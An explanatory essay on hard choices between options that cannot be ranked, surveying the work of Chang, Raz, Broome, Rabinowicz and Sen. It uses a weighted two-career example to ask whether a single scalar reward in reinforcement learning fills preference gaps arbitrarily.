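# Choosing between options that cannot be ranked, and whether a single scalar reward makes such choices arbitrary

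## What does it mean to be unable to rank two options?

Two options are *unranked* for an agent when the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. For example, someone choosing between careers in law and music may find that neither looks better. It would still be wrong to call the careers equal, because a small rise in the lawyer's pay would leave the person just as undecided. Philosophers call such decisions hard choices. In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) describes them as choices in which each option is better in some relevant respect and neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

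Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether some options really cannot be ranked, and what a reasonable person should do when choosing between them. Decision theorists, who study how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices should fit together, have mostly assumed that an agent can rank any two options, ties included. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, inherits that assumption. An agent receives a number for what it does and learns to make the total as large as possible, and any two totals are either equal or one is larger. If people's preferences have gaps, a machine trained this way will settle questions that those people had left open. To judge whether its choices are then arbitrary, and whether another procedure would avoid the problem, we first need to know what a gap is.

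### Preference, indifference and the gap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) roughly defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. The exact definitions start from a weaker relation, "at least as desirable as". An agent prefers A to B if it takes A to be at least as desirable as B but does not take B to be at least as desirable as A. It is indifferent if it takes each to be at least as desirable as the other. If it takes neither to be at least as desirable as the other, it has a *preference gap*.

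*Completeness* is the assumption that there are no gaps, meaning that for any two options, an agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* is the assumption that if A is at least as desirable as B, and B is at least as desirable as C, then A is at least as desirable as C. Transitivity implies that an agent who prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C also prefers A to C. The main argument for gaps relies on this implication.

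To an observer, being unable to rank two options can look like indifference, since a person in either state may just shrug. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two using the example of an apple and a banana. Someone who would be equally satisfied with either fruit has a definite attitude to the pair, which is different from having no preference at all.

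How plausible completeness is depends on what one means by a preference. Many economists have identified preference with choice, or with a disposition to choose. On that view preferences are automatically complete, because the agent has to do something and whatever it does counts as its preference. Most philosophers and decision theorists think of preference as a judgement that explains choice, so a person can choose without having a preference. For instance, probably not everyone has a preference between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, therefore require only that the gaps in a person's preferences can be filled without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

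Gaps in preferences also differ in what it would take to close them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sorts them on that basis. A buyer who has not yet looked into two cars may have a gap that some reading would close, and in only one way. Other gaps can be closed in several ways, and nothing determines which of them the person will take. Some gaps may be impossible to close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Many gaps do no harm, since someone who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

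### Preferences as numbers

A *utility function* gives each option a number, so that the agent prefers the option with the higher number and is indifferent between options with the same number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary because two numbers are either equal or unequal, so the function always represents either indifference or a preference. It cannot represent a gap between A and B, where the agent has neither.

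A utility function of this basic kind records only order, so assigning two options the values 2 and 4 is equivalent to assigning them 2 and 400. A *scalar reward* is a single number that scores outcomes or steps, and the agent aims for the highest expected total. Bowling and colleagues examine the computer scientist Richard Sutton's conjecture that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a number. Because rewards are added up and weighted by probability, their sizes matter as well as their order. Preferences must therefore satisfy further conditions, in addition to completeness, before any reward can represent them.

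### The small improvement argument

Chang uses a choice of dessert to illustrate how to tell unranked options from tied ones. A diner can have lemon sorbet or apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to her at that moment. She tries both. The sorbet is tart and cold, the pie is sweet and warm, and she finds neither tastier. The cook then improves the taste of the pie by adding whipped cream. If the improvement is so slight that she might be mistaken about it, the cook adds a second dollop and some cinnamon. She tries both desserts again and still doesn't find the pie tastier than the sorbet.

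1. The plain pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the one would be better than the other. By step 2 the pie with cream would then be better than the sorbet, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
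5. The plain pie is therefore neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

Chang tests decision theory with a choice between desserts because the diner is the authority on what tastes good to her, so it is hard to argue that she lacks information that would settle the choice. A patient has the same authority in a more serious choice, such as between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. There is disagreement about whether people also have this authority over careers and moral questions, or whether those options do have a ranking that is hidden or vague.

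The argument predates the dessert example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Savage wanted only a behavioural test for telling preference from indifference. As far as Chang knows, Ronald de Sousa was the first to draw a conclusion about incomparability, in 1974. He imagined a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. In 1986, Joseph Raz compared successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and noted that a slight improvement in the legal career need not make it the better of the two. Derek Parfit used the example of two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize.

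Chang objects to some of these versions because they often improve an option by adding something, such as a dollar or a beach holiday, that may have had no bearing on the original comparison. If the options are first compared as careers and then as careers plus holidays, the premises no longer concern the same comparison. Chang therefore insists on naming the respect in which the options are compared, which she calls the covering consideration, and keeping to it throughout. Adding whipped cream to the pie meets this requirement because the options were being compared on taste, and the cream improves the pie's taste.

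Step 4 has a more serious difficulty because it relies on transitivity. Thomas Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the diner's three judgements can be used against transitivity instead of completeness. If we keep the judgements and assume completeness, the plain pie and the sorbet must be equally good, since neither is better, and transitivity fails. A third option is to keep both principles and deny that a fully rational diner would make those three judgements. Raleigh concludes that the argument by itself gives no reason to give up completeness in particular, and that the question has to be settled by the independent reasons for and against each principle.

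He is plainly right about the logic, but the reasons for doubting transitivity bear less on the dessert case than they seem to. In a classic counterexample, there are a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who takes her coffee black cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and counts them as equally good, yet she clearly prefers the cup without sugar to the cup with 999 grains. The diner could be in the same position if the sorbet lay between the two pies in tastiness, too close to either for her to notice the difference. But then the pies could differ by at most twice the largest difference she can miss. If one pie is better than the other by more than that, and she still cannot rank the sorbet against either, an inability to taste small differences is not the explanation.

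In other counterexamples, different features count in different comparisons, as when someone compares one pair of cars for speed, another for safety and a third for looks. Fixing the covering consideration makes this harder but does not rule it out, because even a single consideration such as tastiness has several aspects.

Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity. He also quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. A 2016 study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter, which put hard cases to ordinary people, is of limited help. Chang cites it as evidence that people make the judgements in the argument's premises, while Raleigh reads it as suggesting that a significant majority would violate transitivity. The small improvement test is still a good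 way to find pairs that complete and transitive preferences cannot accommodate, but blaming completeness takes a further judgement, which is probably sound.

### Values without a common unit

Two values can be compared even if no common unit measures them, so the lack of a common measure for tartness and sweetness would not by itself explain the diner's trouble. Philosophers call values with no common unit *incommensurable*, and have often treated them as impossible to compare. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject traces the word to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that the ratio of a regular pentagon's diagonal to its side cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers, even though the diagonal is clearly longer.

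The same is true of values. A lifetime achievement contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie does, even though no unit measures both contributions. Similarly, in the second step of the dessert argument, pie with cream is better than pie without it, though nobody supposes that cream adds a precise number of units of pleasure. A choice between options with incommensurable values can therefore be easy.

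Conversely, options that cannot be ranked always lack a single unit that measures everything that matters about them, because measuring them in that unit would rank them or show them to be equal. But they need not involve several different values. The diner cares only about taste, and one pleasure can differ from another in quality as well as in quantity.

The literature's terminology is inconsistent. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "incommensurable" to two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. This report calls such options "unranked". *Incomparable* is a stronger term, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between the options. Unranked options may or may not be incomparable, since Chang and others hold that options can be comparable in a further way, which Chang calls parity.

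### Two careers and a range of weights

A ranking can have gaps even when every factor has a score. For example, career A scores 10 on salary and 5 on working environment, while career B scores 5 on salary and 10 on environment. Each career's overall score is a weighted average of these two scores. If *w* is the weight on salary and 1 − *w* is the weight on environment, A scores 5 + 5*w* and B scores 10 − 5*w*.

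Now suppose the person choosing has no exact weight in mind. She thinks salary and environment matter about equally, and on reflection she would accept any salary weight from 0.4 to 0.6. One point of salary makes up for losing two-thirds of a point of environment at the lowest weight, and one and a half points at the highest. The natural rule is that she prefers one career to another if it scores higher at every weight she accepts, and is indifferent if the scores are equal at every such weight. The table gives the scores at the two ends of her range and in the middle.

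| Weight on salary | B | A | A with salary 11 | A with salary 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 8 | 8.6 | 9.8 |

Career B scores higher at a weight of 0.4 and career A scores higher at 0.6, so the two are unranked. Raising A's salary score to 11 improves A at every weight, but B still scores higher at 0.4, so the pair stays unranked, as in the dessert case. In general, A beats B when A's salary score is above 5/*w*. This threshold is highest at the lowest acceptable weight, so A beats B at every acceptable weight only if its salary score is above 5/0.4, or 12.5. Likewise, B beats A at every acceptable weight only if A's salary score is below 5/0.6, or about 8.3. The careers are unranked between those limits, a range of more than four points.

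By contrast, the two careers would truly tie, at 7.5 each, if the person were certain that the right weight was exactly 0.5. The smallest raise would then put A ahead.

The range of weights need not reflect ignorance about the jobs. In her 1997 essay, Chang considers an appointments committee comparing two philosophers for talent, which includes originality, insight and clarity. There may be no single correct way to weigh these qualities, so different weightings can rank the philosophers differently. But, Chang argues, different weightings would also give opposite rankings of one candidate and a near-double who is slightly more proficient technically and slightly less clear, and it is hard to believe that such similar people cannot be compared. Opposite results from acceptable weights are therefore a reason to deny that either option is better or that the two are equal, but they don't show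 that the options are incomparable.

The example also illustrates Jeffrey's milder requirement. Any single weight in the range produces a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every preference the person already had. Kangyu Wang (2025) observes in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?* that designers typically build learning agents to balance several objectives, and that the simplest way to do this is a weighted sum. Suppose an engineer sets the weight on salary at 0.55. A then scores 7.75 and B 7.25, so the machine will recommend A every time. This contradicts none of the person's preferences, but it adds a preference for A over B that she did not have.

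### What people mean by "arbitrary"

The obvious complaint about that recommendation is that it is arbitrary, and the word can carry at least three different complaints.

In one sense, a choice is arbitrary when the reasons, taken together, do not favour the chosen option over the rejected one. This is the usual sense in the philosophy of hard choices; in *Hard Choices*, an arbitrary selection is one that reasons do not guide. Job A's higher salary is a reason to take A, and job B's better environment is a reason to take B, but overall the reasons favour neither. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins also chooses arbitrarily in this sense, and nobody thinks worse of the shopper for it.

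A different complaint is that the result depended on something with no bearing on which career is better. This might have been a coin toss, the alphabetical order of the employers' names, or the figure 0.55, which the engineer typed in because the program needed a number there to run. If the engineer had typed 0.45, the machine would have recommended B.

People also call decisions arbitrary when they treat like cases differently. If an adviser sends one client into career A and another, with the same tastes and prospects, into career B, the second client may want to know why, even if she has no objection to B.

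Whether any of this wrongs anybody is a separate question. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman consider the complaint that arbitrary decisions by algorithms wrong the people they affect, and argue that arbitrariness is not a moral concern except in special circumstances.

Fixing one fault does not fix the others either. An adviser who thinks each case through afresh may settle on a weight of 0.4 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday. Both weights are acceptable and the adviser flips no coin, but recommends B to Monday's client and A to Tuesday's. The engineer's program gives everyone the same answer, but that answer depends on a default weight. The engineer could replace the default with the average of the weights given by a thousand clients. If the average were 0.55, the weight would no longer be an accident of programming, but a client who accepts anything from 0.4 to 0.6 would still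 have no reason of her own to choose A over B.

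## Are some options truly unranked, or is the ranking only unknown or vague?

A client who accepts any salary weight from 0.4 to 0.6 cannot say which of the two careers is better. There may be no fact about which is better, or one weight in that range may be correct and she has not found it. In the second case, the engineer who chose 0.55 was guessing at a fact and could have been wrong. Philosophers have five main explanations of hard choices. The ranking may exist but be unknown. The word "better" may be too vague to determine a ranking. The options may be incomparable, or they may be comparable in a fourth way that is neither better, worse nor equal. Or several different preferences between them may all be reasonable.

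### Ignorance

Chang grants in *Hard Choices* that ignorance is perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of why choices are hard. Careers differ in many ways, most of these differences lie in the future, and anyone who weighs them will make mistakes. Ignorance also explains the result of the small improvement test without any gap in the ranking. Suppose one weight is correct and the client knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Career A is better than B if the correct weight is above 0.5. Raising A's salary score from 10 to 11 lowers that threshold to about 0.45. The client still doesn't know whether the correct weight is above the threshold, so she still hesitates.

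But the raise should give her good reason to take A if she is merely unsure of the weight. If she thinks every weight in the range is equally likely, the raise increases the probability that A is better from 50 to about 73 percent and A's expected score from 7.5 to 8, while B's stays at 7.5. Yet people facing hard choices often feel that a small raise doesn't settle the matter. Either they are being unreasonable, or they can't assign probabilities to the weights, or the choice is hard for some reason besides not knowing the weights.

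Chang's own objection rests on the diner's authority over what tastes better to her now. Within a margin of error, her judgement makes it true that one dessert tastes better to her, so when she finds neither tastier, she has not missed any further fact. Her difficulty comes from how the desserts relate to each other.

Nobody has that kind of authority over which career would be better. Chang replies that knowledge is too high a standard for practical purposes. A commuter who is fairly sure she switched off the kitchen lights need not go home to check, but being fairly sure would not be enough if she might have left a baby in a closed car. "Practical certainty" is confidence that is high enough for what is at stake. Chang thinks people can be practically certain that two careers are not equal and that neither is better.

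The argument from taste works well against ordinary ignorance, the kind that another mouthful would remove. The extension to careers is weaker. The commuter remembers flicking the switch, but it is less clear what could show that two careers have no ranking, rather than one that the person choosing can't find. There is also a kind of ignorance that no tasting would remove. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that even a word like "bald" has an exact boundary, which nobody can discover. If "tastier" has one too, the diner may not be a reliable judge of cases near it.

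### Vagueness

In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), John Broome argues that hard choices involve nothing more than vagueness. He takes up Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who can stay with his mother or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. The option of staying remains the same, while the crossing varies from easy to so dangerous that he will probably never arrive. Leaving is definitely better if the crossing is easy, and staying is definitely better if it is that dangerous. Neither is definitely better for some crossings in between.

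Broome thinks this zone contains only borderline cases, like the colours between red and orange. His opponents think that in at least part of it, leaving is definitely neither better nor worse nor equally good.

On one standard theory, a vague word has many admissible exact meanings, called sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true when it is true on all of them. In the career example, we can treat each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as a sharpening of "better career". At every weight, either A is better, B is better or they tie. So it is definitely true that one of the three holds, although it is not definite which. On this view betterness is complete, but the client has no settled meaning for "better".

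Broome's main formal argument is that hard cases come in degrees. As A's salary score rises, A seems to get closer to being better than B. Vagueness accounts for this easily. With a salary score of 9, A is better at weights above 0.56; with 10, above 0.50; with 11, above 0.45; and with 12, above 0.42. Each raise adds weights at which A is better and removes none. If A were definitely not better than B at any of the four salaries, it would be harder to say what was increasing. Broome does not claim this settles the matter, since his opponents could account for the degrees in some other way.

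He once had a stronger argument, based on what he called the collapsing principle. Suppose it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X. Y then has the higher standing, so according to the principle Y is definitely better. This conflicts with the view that there is a range of definitely unranked options with vague boundaries. At each boundary, one option would be only borderline better while the other was definitely not better, but the principle implies that the first is definitely better.

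Luke Elson refuted the principle with an example about choosing a holiday destination. He prefers large countries to countries that are not large, and otherwise does not care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better and therefore definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which contradicts the first result. Broome accepts the counterexample and now says only that the principle may hold in common cases. He puts more weight on what vagueness implies about sequences of choices that end in a loss.

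### Does a sharper concept settle the choice?

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, objects that we can resolve vagueness by decree, but not hard choices. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But if someone torn between investment banking and interior design decides to count banking as the better career, the question of how the two careers compare is still open. Chang calls this leftover question "resolutional remainder".

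Defenders of vagueness have tried to explain the remainder away as worry, since a career is a serious matter and other sensible people would have stipulated differently. Chang answers with the example of a primary school teacher comparing two very different finger paintings. The teacher need not be anxious about the comparison, but declaring Timmy's painting more beautiful than Tommy's still doesn't settle whether it is. Chang therefore takes the remainder to be a fact about the comparison, whatever anyone feels.

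Chang allows that "good life" may be vague, since applying it means drawing a line among similar lives. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) use this kind of case against the objection. They describe a long ladder of careers, alternating between music and law, in which each career is hard to compare with the next, the bottom one is not good and the top one is. It never seems right to say that one career is good and the one just below it is not. Yet the line has to fall somewhere, so "good career" is vague if anything is. Dorr and colleagues do not believe that a person could happily stipulate where the good careers begin while still being unable to say how neighbouring careers compare.

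That seems right. A definition of "good" would do little to help someone who wonders whether her career is a good one, just as a definition of "better" does little to help the person choosing between banking and design. Resolutional remainder may well be real, but it seems to be a feature of questions about value in general, including vague ones.

### The case for a complete ranking

Dorr and colleagues go further than defending vagueness and argue that full comparability is part of the logic of comparative words such as "better", "funnier" and "healthier". In their view, if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, then one is at least as good as the other. The requirement that both things can be assessed excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the number five is bluer than a song.

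Dorr and colleagues draw part of their evidence from how people reason. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better" sounds like a valid inference. If the papers could be unranked, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Dorr and colleagues find the same pattern with other comparatives, even invented ones, and argue that rival explanations of why the inference sounds valid fail.

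Another of their arguments uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which holds that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose a music career and a slightly better-paid version of it are both unranked against some law career. If this is possible at all, it should be possible at any level of pay, including the point where music careers start to be good. At that point, the better-paid version is good and the other is not. If the law career is good, it is better than the worse-paid music career. If the law career is not good, the better-paid music career is better. Either way, the law career cannot be unranked against both music careers.

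Someone who believes in gaps can reject the principle, but must then accept that a good career may not be better than one that isn't good. If a career counts as good when it scores at least 7.5 at every weight the client accepts, then a version of career A with a salary score of 12 is good, since it scores between 7.8 and 9.2. Career B is not, since it scores only 7 at a weight of 0.6. But at a weight of 0.4, B scores 8 and the improved A scores 7.8, so the improved A is not better than B. This is not a contradiction, but it sounds odd, and Dorr and colleagues treat that oddness as evidence for the principle. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintain that options can be incomparable.

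In response to the small improvement argument, Dorr and colleagues think that people who say "neither is better" often mean only that neither is definitely better, much as one might say that a man is not bald but not *not* bald either. On that reading, the premises express only vagueness, and it doesn't follow that the ranking has a gap. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes a similar point, that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vagueness. Dorr and colleagues also suspect that the argument proves too much. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that, if so, one more term of teaching would have put either of them ahead.

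The linguistic evidence against gaps in the ranking is stronger than defenders of gaps tend to admit, but it concerns the word "better". The client can accept everything Dorr and colleagues say about that word and still have no preference between A and B. Even a complete ranking is of little use to her if its boundaries are too vague for anyone to locate.

### Incomparability

Joseph Raz takes the small improvement test at face value and concludes that such options are incomparable. *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot, 2008) describes his view that a person can use reason to work out which options are eligible, but must use her will to choose among them.

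Andersson and Herlitz explain one of Raz's arguments, about relationships, using the example of money and time with one's spouse. Raz thinks that having such a relationship partly consists in believing that it cannot be exchanged for money, so a person who believed it could be would lack the relationship. The observation about marriage is a good one, but a person might also refuse the trade because the marriage is worth far more than the money. The argument also does not apply to the two careers or the two desserts, which people compare without damaging anything.

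Values can be comparable without sharing a common unit, so the more general argument, that the values at stake are too different to weigh against each other, is not enough. Raz needs a reason to think that comparison fails in these particular cases. The small improvement test shows only that neither option is better than the other and that they are not equally good.

### Parity: a difference with size but no direction

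Chang thinks that a fourth relation holds instead. *Hard Choices* starts from the difference in value between two options in some respect. If one option is better, the difference is greater than zero and favours that option. If they are equally good, the difference is zero and favours neither. If they are incomparable, there is no difference between them, not even a difference of zero. This leaves room for a difference that is greater than zero but favours neither option, and two options with such a difference are *on a par*.

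The sorbet and the pie are meant to be an example. The sorbet doesn't differ from itself in tastiness, but Chang thinks it differs from the pie, because pleasures have quality as well as quantity. If only quantity mattered, we could expect one pleasure in every pair to be more than, less than or equal to the other, as with weights. When quality matters too, a thimbleful of sorbet can still be worse than a generous slice of pie, while a full bowl can be similar in tastiness to the pie without being better, worse or equal.

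Two desserts can differ in flavour without differing in how tasty they are, just as two ropes can differ in colour without differing in length. To show that the desserts differ in tastiness, Chang therefore has to rely on the small improvement argument, which rules out a zero difference if its premises are true.

The range of weights may illustrate such a difference, although Chang does not define parity this way. A's score minus B's is −1 at a weight of 0.4, zero at 0.5 and +1 at 0.6, so the difference has some size but no single direction. For two careers with the same scores on both counts, the difference would be zero at every weight.

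### The chaining argument

Chang needs a separate argument that hard choices involve parity rather than incomparability, because describing parity doesn't show that they do. She starts with Mozart, who is more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, so the two are comparable. Talentlessi could then improve a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no small improvement can make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

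The two careers that Boot takes from Chang's work illustrate the argument. A third career, C, has the same environment score as A, 5, but a salary score of only 1. C is worse than B on both dimensions, so C and B are comparable. Chang's premise is that a small change in one dimension cannot make two comparable options incomparable. So if C's salary score rises one point at a time, C remains comparable with B after each raise. After nine raises, C is the same as A, so A and B must be comparable. If neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par.

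Boot finds the fault at a particular raise. Until the salary score reaches 5, the growing career is not ahead of B on either dimension, so nobody has to weigh salary against environment. The next raise puts it ahead on salary while it is still behind on environment. A change in salary alone has therefore made it necessary to weigh the two dimensions against each other, and Raz and Chang disagree about whether anyone can do that.

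Chang had already excluded from the premise cases where more of a good thing makes an option worse and cases where an increase introduces a new value. In response to an objection like Boot's, Chang added that the premise applies only where there is already a tradeoff to make. The chain could then start from a career that scores 6 on salary and 5 on environment. Most people would call this career worse than B, which scores five points higher on environment and only one point lower on salary.

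Boot replies that this judgement assumes the two values can be weighed against each other, which is what Chang has to prove. If the salary advantage were a few cents, we could ignore it and compare the careers on environment alone. But that doesn't show that the careers are comparable when the advantage is large enough to matter. Boot calls the inference from the first case to the second the "insignificant amount fallacy".

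Boot is right about the raise that first creates a tradeoff, but asks too much after that. The client can judge the career scoring 6 and 5 to be worse than B without an exact exchange rate, because B scores higher at every weight she accepts. She can keep making that judgement until the salary score passes about 8.3, well after the tradeoff first appears. The two careers then become unranked.

The trouble with Chang's premise arises at the point in the series where a small raise stops B from being better. Everyone has to agree that there is such a point, and it is unclear why a raise that can do this could not also make the careers incomparable. Paradoxes about vagueness also typically rely on a long series of steps that each seem too small to matter, such as taking grains from a heap one by one. Elson has argued that the chaining argument relies on vagueness in the same way. Chang replies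 that "comparable" could be vague only if "better", "worse", "equally good" or "on a par" were vague too. But "better" surely is vague in a case like this one, so the reply doesn't remove the worry. The argument leaves parity as a possible description of the careers but doesn't show that it is the right one.

### Several permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz keeps parity but explains it in terms of attitudes. On his account, as Andersson and Herlitz summarise it, X is better than Y if it is rationally required to prefer X, and the two are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Rabinowicz has since developed the approach with Alan Hájek.

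A person can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent or have a preference gap. Any one or more of these four attitudes might be permissible, so the scheme allows fifteen combinations. X and Y are equally good when indifference is the only permissible attitude. They are naturally classed as incomparable when a gap is the only permissible attitude.

In the careers example, each weight between 0.4 and 0.6 now represents a preference ordering that a reasonable person could have. One client may settle on 0.45 and prefer B, while another may settle on 0.55 and prefer A, and neither is making a mistake. Each client has complete preferences even though neither career is better. The account therefore distinguishes whether the options have a ranking from whether the person choosing has one.

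Dorr and colleagues object that the account breaks the ordinary link between "at least as good as" and "better". Suppose reason permits a person to prefer X to Y or to be indifferent between them, but permits no other attitude. On this account, X is then at least as good as Y, and Y is not at least as good as X. Normally that would make X better, but here it does not, because reason does not require a preference for X. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. It is a real problem for the definitions, but it does not undermine the idea that reasonable people can differ over salary and working conditions.

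Rabinowicz's account uses the same arithmetic as Broome's, with a set of complete orderings, one for each weight. Broome treats these orderings as ways of making "better" precise, while Rabinowicz treats them as preferences that a person may have. They disagree about whether it is definitely true that neither career is better, and no calculation with the weights will settle that.

### What people's choices can reveal

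Messerli and Reuter (2017) describe *Hard Cases of Comparison* as the first empirical investigation of hard cases. They found the violations of transitivity that Raleigh cites. They also devised a test for incomparability and found that, in some hard cases, people do not regard the options as incomparable. They think that parity, or a looser relation of rough equality, fits their results better.

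A person whose ranking has a gap may give answers that look intransitive even if her underlying judgements are not. If she has to answer "better", "worse" or "equal", she may well say "equal" because it is the least wrong of the three, and she may then deny that a small improvement makes a difference. Later experiments found that most people violate transitivity only when the hard choice is important. This counts against the view that a choice of dessert has the same structure as a choice of career. But people may just be readier to call two options equal, and to let a small bonus decide, when little is at stake.

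Choices alone provide less information about someone's preferences than her answers to questions. If she has to take one of two jobs and takes A, she may prefer it, be indifferent, or have a preference gap, meaning that she doesn't rank the jobs even as equal. If she takes A one day and B the next, she may also have changed her mind or made a mistake. An experimenter can offer a third option, such as leaving the choice to a random device, but an indifferent person may accept it as readily as a person with a gap, and some people may accept it because they like to hedge.

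A small bonus, as in the small improvement test, is more informative. An experimenter could vary the bonus to estimate how wide the gap is, which for the client would run from a salary score of about 8.3 to 12.5. But someone who is unsure of the correct weight and too cautious to bet on it might hesitate over the same range. Giving people more information could help distinguish the two cases, since hesitation caused by ignorance should shrink as they learn, whereas a true gap may remain.

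Choices alone cannot show whether vagueness, incomparability, parity or permissible preferences is the right account. All four can fit everything the client does and still differ on what is true of the careers. Experimenters can ask people whether they find two options comparable, and Messerli and Reuter did a version of this, but the answers record what people think about the options, and people may be wrong.

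### Tossing a coin

The explanations do differ on whether the client may toss a coin. If the ranking is merely unknown, a coin may give her the worse career. Tossing one is then sensible only if her evidence is evenly balanced and finding out more isn't worthwhile. In that case, even a small raise in either career should settle the choice.

If "better" is vague, which options someone may choose depends on the rule that connects value with choice. Andersson and Herlitz describe a rule under which choosing an option is rational if it is at least as good as every alternative on at least one sharpening. Under this rule, the client may toss a coin whenever A's salary score is between 8.3 and 12.5. In his chapter, Broome instead lets permissibility come in degrees, so that choosing A becomes more permissible as A improves. At a salary score of 12, A is better at more than nine-tenths of the weights,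 so a fair coin would seem inappropriate.

Raz leaves the choice between incomparable options to the will, so a person could presumably decide by flipping a coin. *Hard Choices* distinguishes two ways of selecting without a reason. People *pick* between options they have concluded are equally good, which is a rational response to that conclusion. Between incomparable options they can only *plump*, which is not an exercise of rational agency because they have no conclusion to respond to about how the options compare.

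Options on a par also differ from equally good options. Chang holds that tossing a coin is always permissible between equally good options, but she sees hard choices as opportunities for people to determine the direction of their own lives. Someone who chooses a career by tossing a coin gives up that opportunity.

On Rabinowicz's account, tossing a coin does no harm if the client has not yet formed a preference. But if she has come to prefer A, as she is entitled to, and the coin lands on B, following it would mean acting against her preference.

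In experiments, most people found it appropriate to settle even hard choices at random. Philosophers have often taken reluctance to do this as a mark of hard choices, but given these results, their reluctance is not good evidence for parity or against vagueness.

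## Can a choice be rational when reasons favour neither option?

Suppose the client takes career A. A friend might ask whether that was reasonable, and why she took A rather than B. If A is the better career, that answers both questions. If the careers are unranked, she can say that taking A was reasonable because B was no better. But she could have said the same about taking B, so this doesn't explain why she took A rather than B. People who disagree about whether hard choices can be rational are often answering different questions of these two kinds.

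Boot separates the questions by defining three kinds of justified choice. A choice is "rationally required" if the chosen option is better than the alternative, "rationally indifferent" if the two are equally good, and "rationally permissible" if the chosen option is merely not worse. Boot counts required and indifferent choices as completely justified, because the chosen option is at least as good as the rejected one. A shopper choosing between two identical tins has no reason to take one over the other, but she doesn't need one, because the tins are the same in every respect she cares about. The two careers would give the client very different lives, and her reasons for taking one do not outweigh her reasons for taking the other. Boot therefore considers a choice between them permissible but incompletely justified.

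### Optimal and undominated options

In *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray contrasts two standards of permissible choice. The more familiar one requires an option to be *optimal*, meaning at least as good as every available alternative. The other, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed and which works for preferences with gaps, requires an option to be *undominated*, or in Sen's term maximal, meaning that no available alternative is better. When preferences are complete, the same options meet both standards, because an option that is not worse than another must be at least as good. When preferences have gaps, an option can be undominated without being optimal.

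Gray's example has three options: saving a life, winning a sum of money, and winning a larger sum. Someone prefers the larger sum to the smaller one but cannot rank saving the life against either. The larger sum dominates the smaller one. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are both undominated, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other. The same is true if the client chooses among B, A, and A with its salary score raised to 11. She may take B or the improved A, although no option is optimal. She may not take the original A, although she could have if B had been the only alternative.

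The story of Buridan's ass shows why it matters whether a rational choice must be optimal or only undominated. A hungry donkey stands between two haystacks, finds no reason to prefer either, and starves. If the haystacks are equally good, both are optimal, and the donkey starves only because it waits for one to be strictly better. But if one haystack is larger and the other fresher, and the donkey can't rank them, neither is optimal. If the donkey accepts only optimal options, it starves, even though eating from either haystack would be better. It can eat from either one if it accepts any undominated option. As Boot reports, Sen blames the donkey's death on its own irrationality, since it could rationally have chosen either haystack.

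People are often in the donkey's position. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that they may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging their options. If both of the client's job offers expire on Friday, doing nothing leaves her with neither job, which is worse than having either.

Sen's standard always leaves something to choose if the number of options is finite and the preferences are not cyclic. Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, asks whether that is enough. He defines a hard choice as one in which the agent cannot make a rationally justified choice. He argues that people face a hard choice when incomplete preferences prevent them from optimising, but not when cyclic preferences do.

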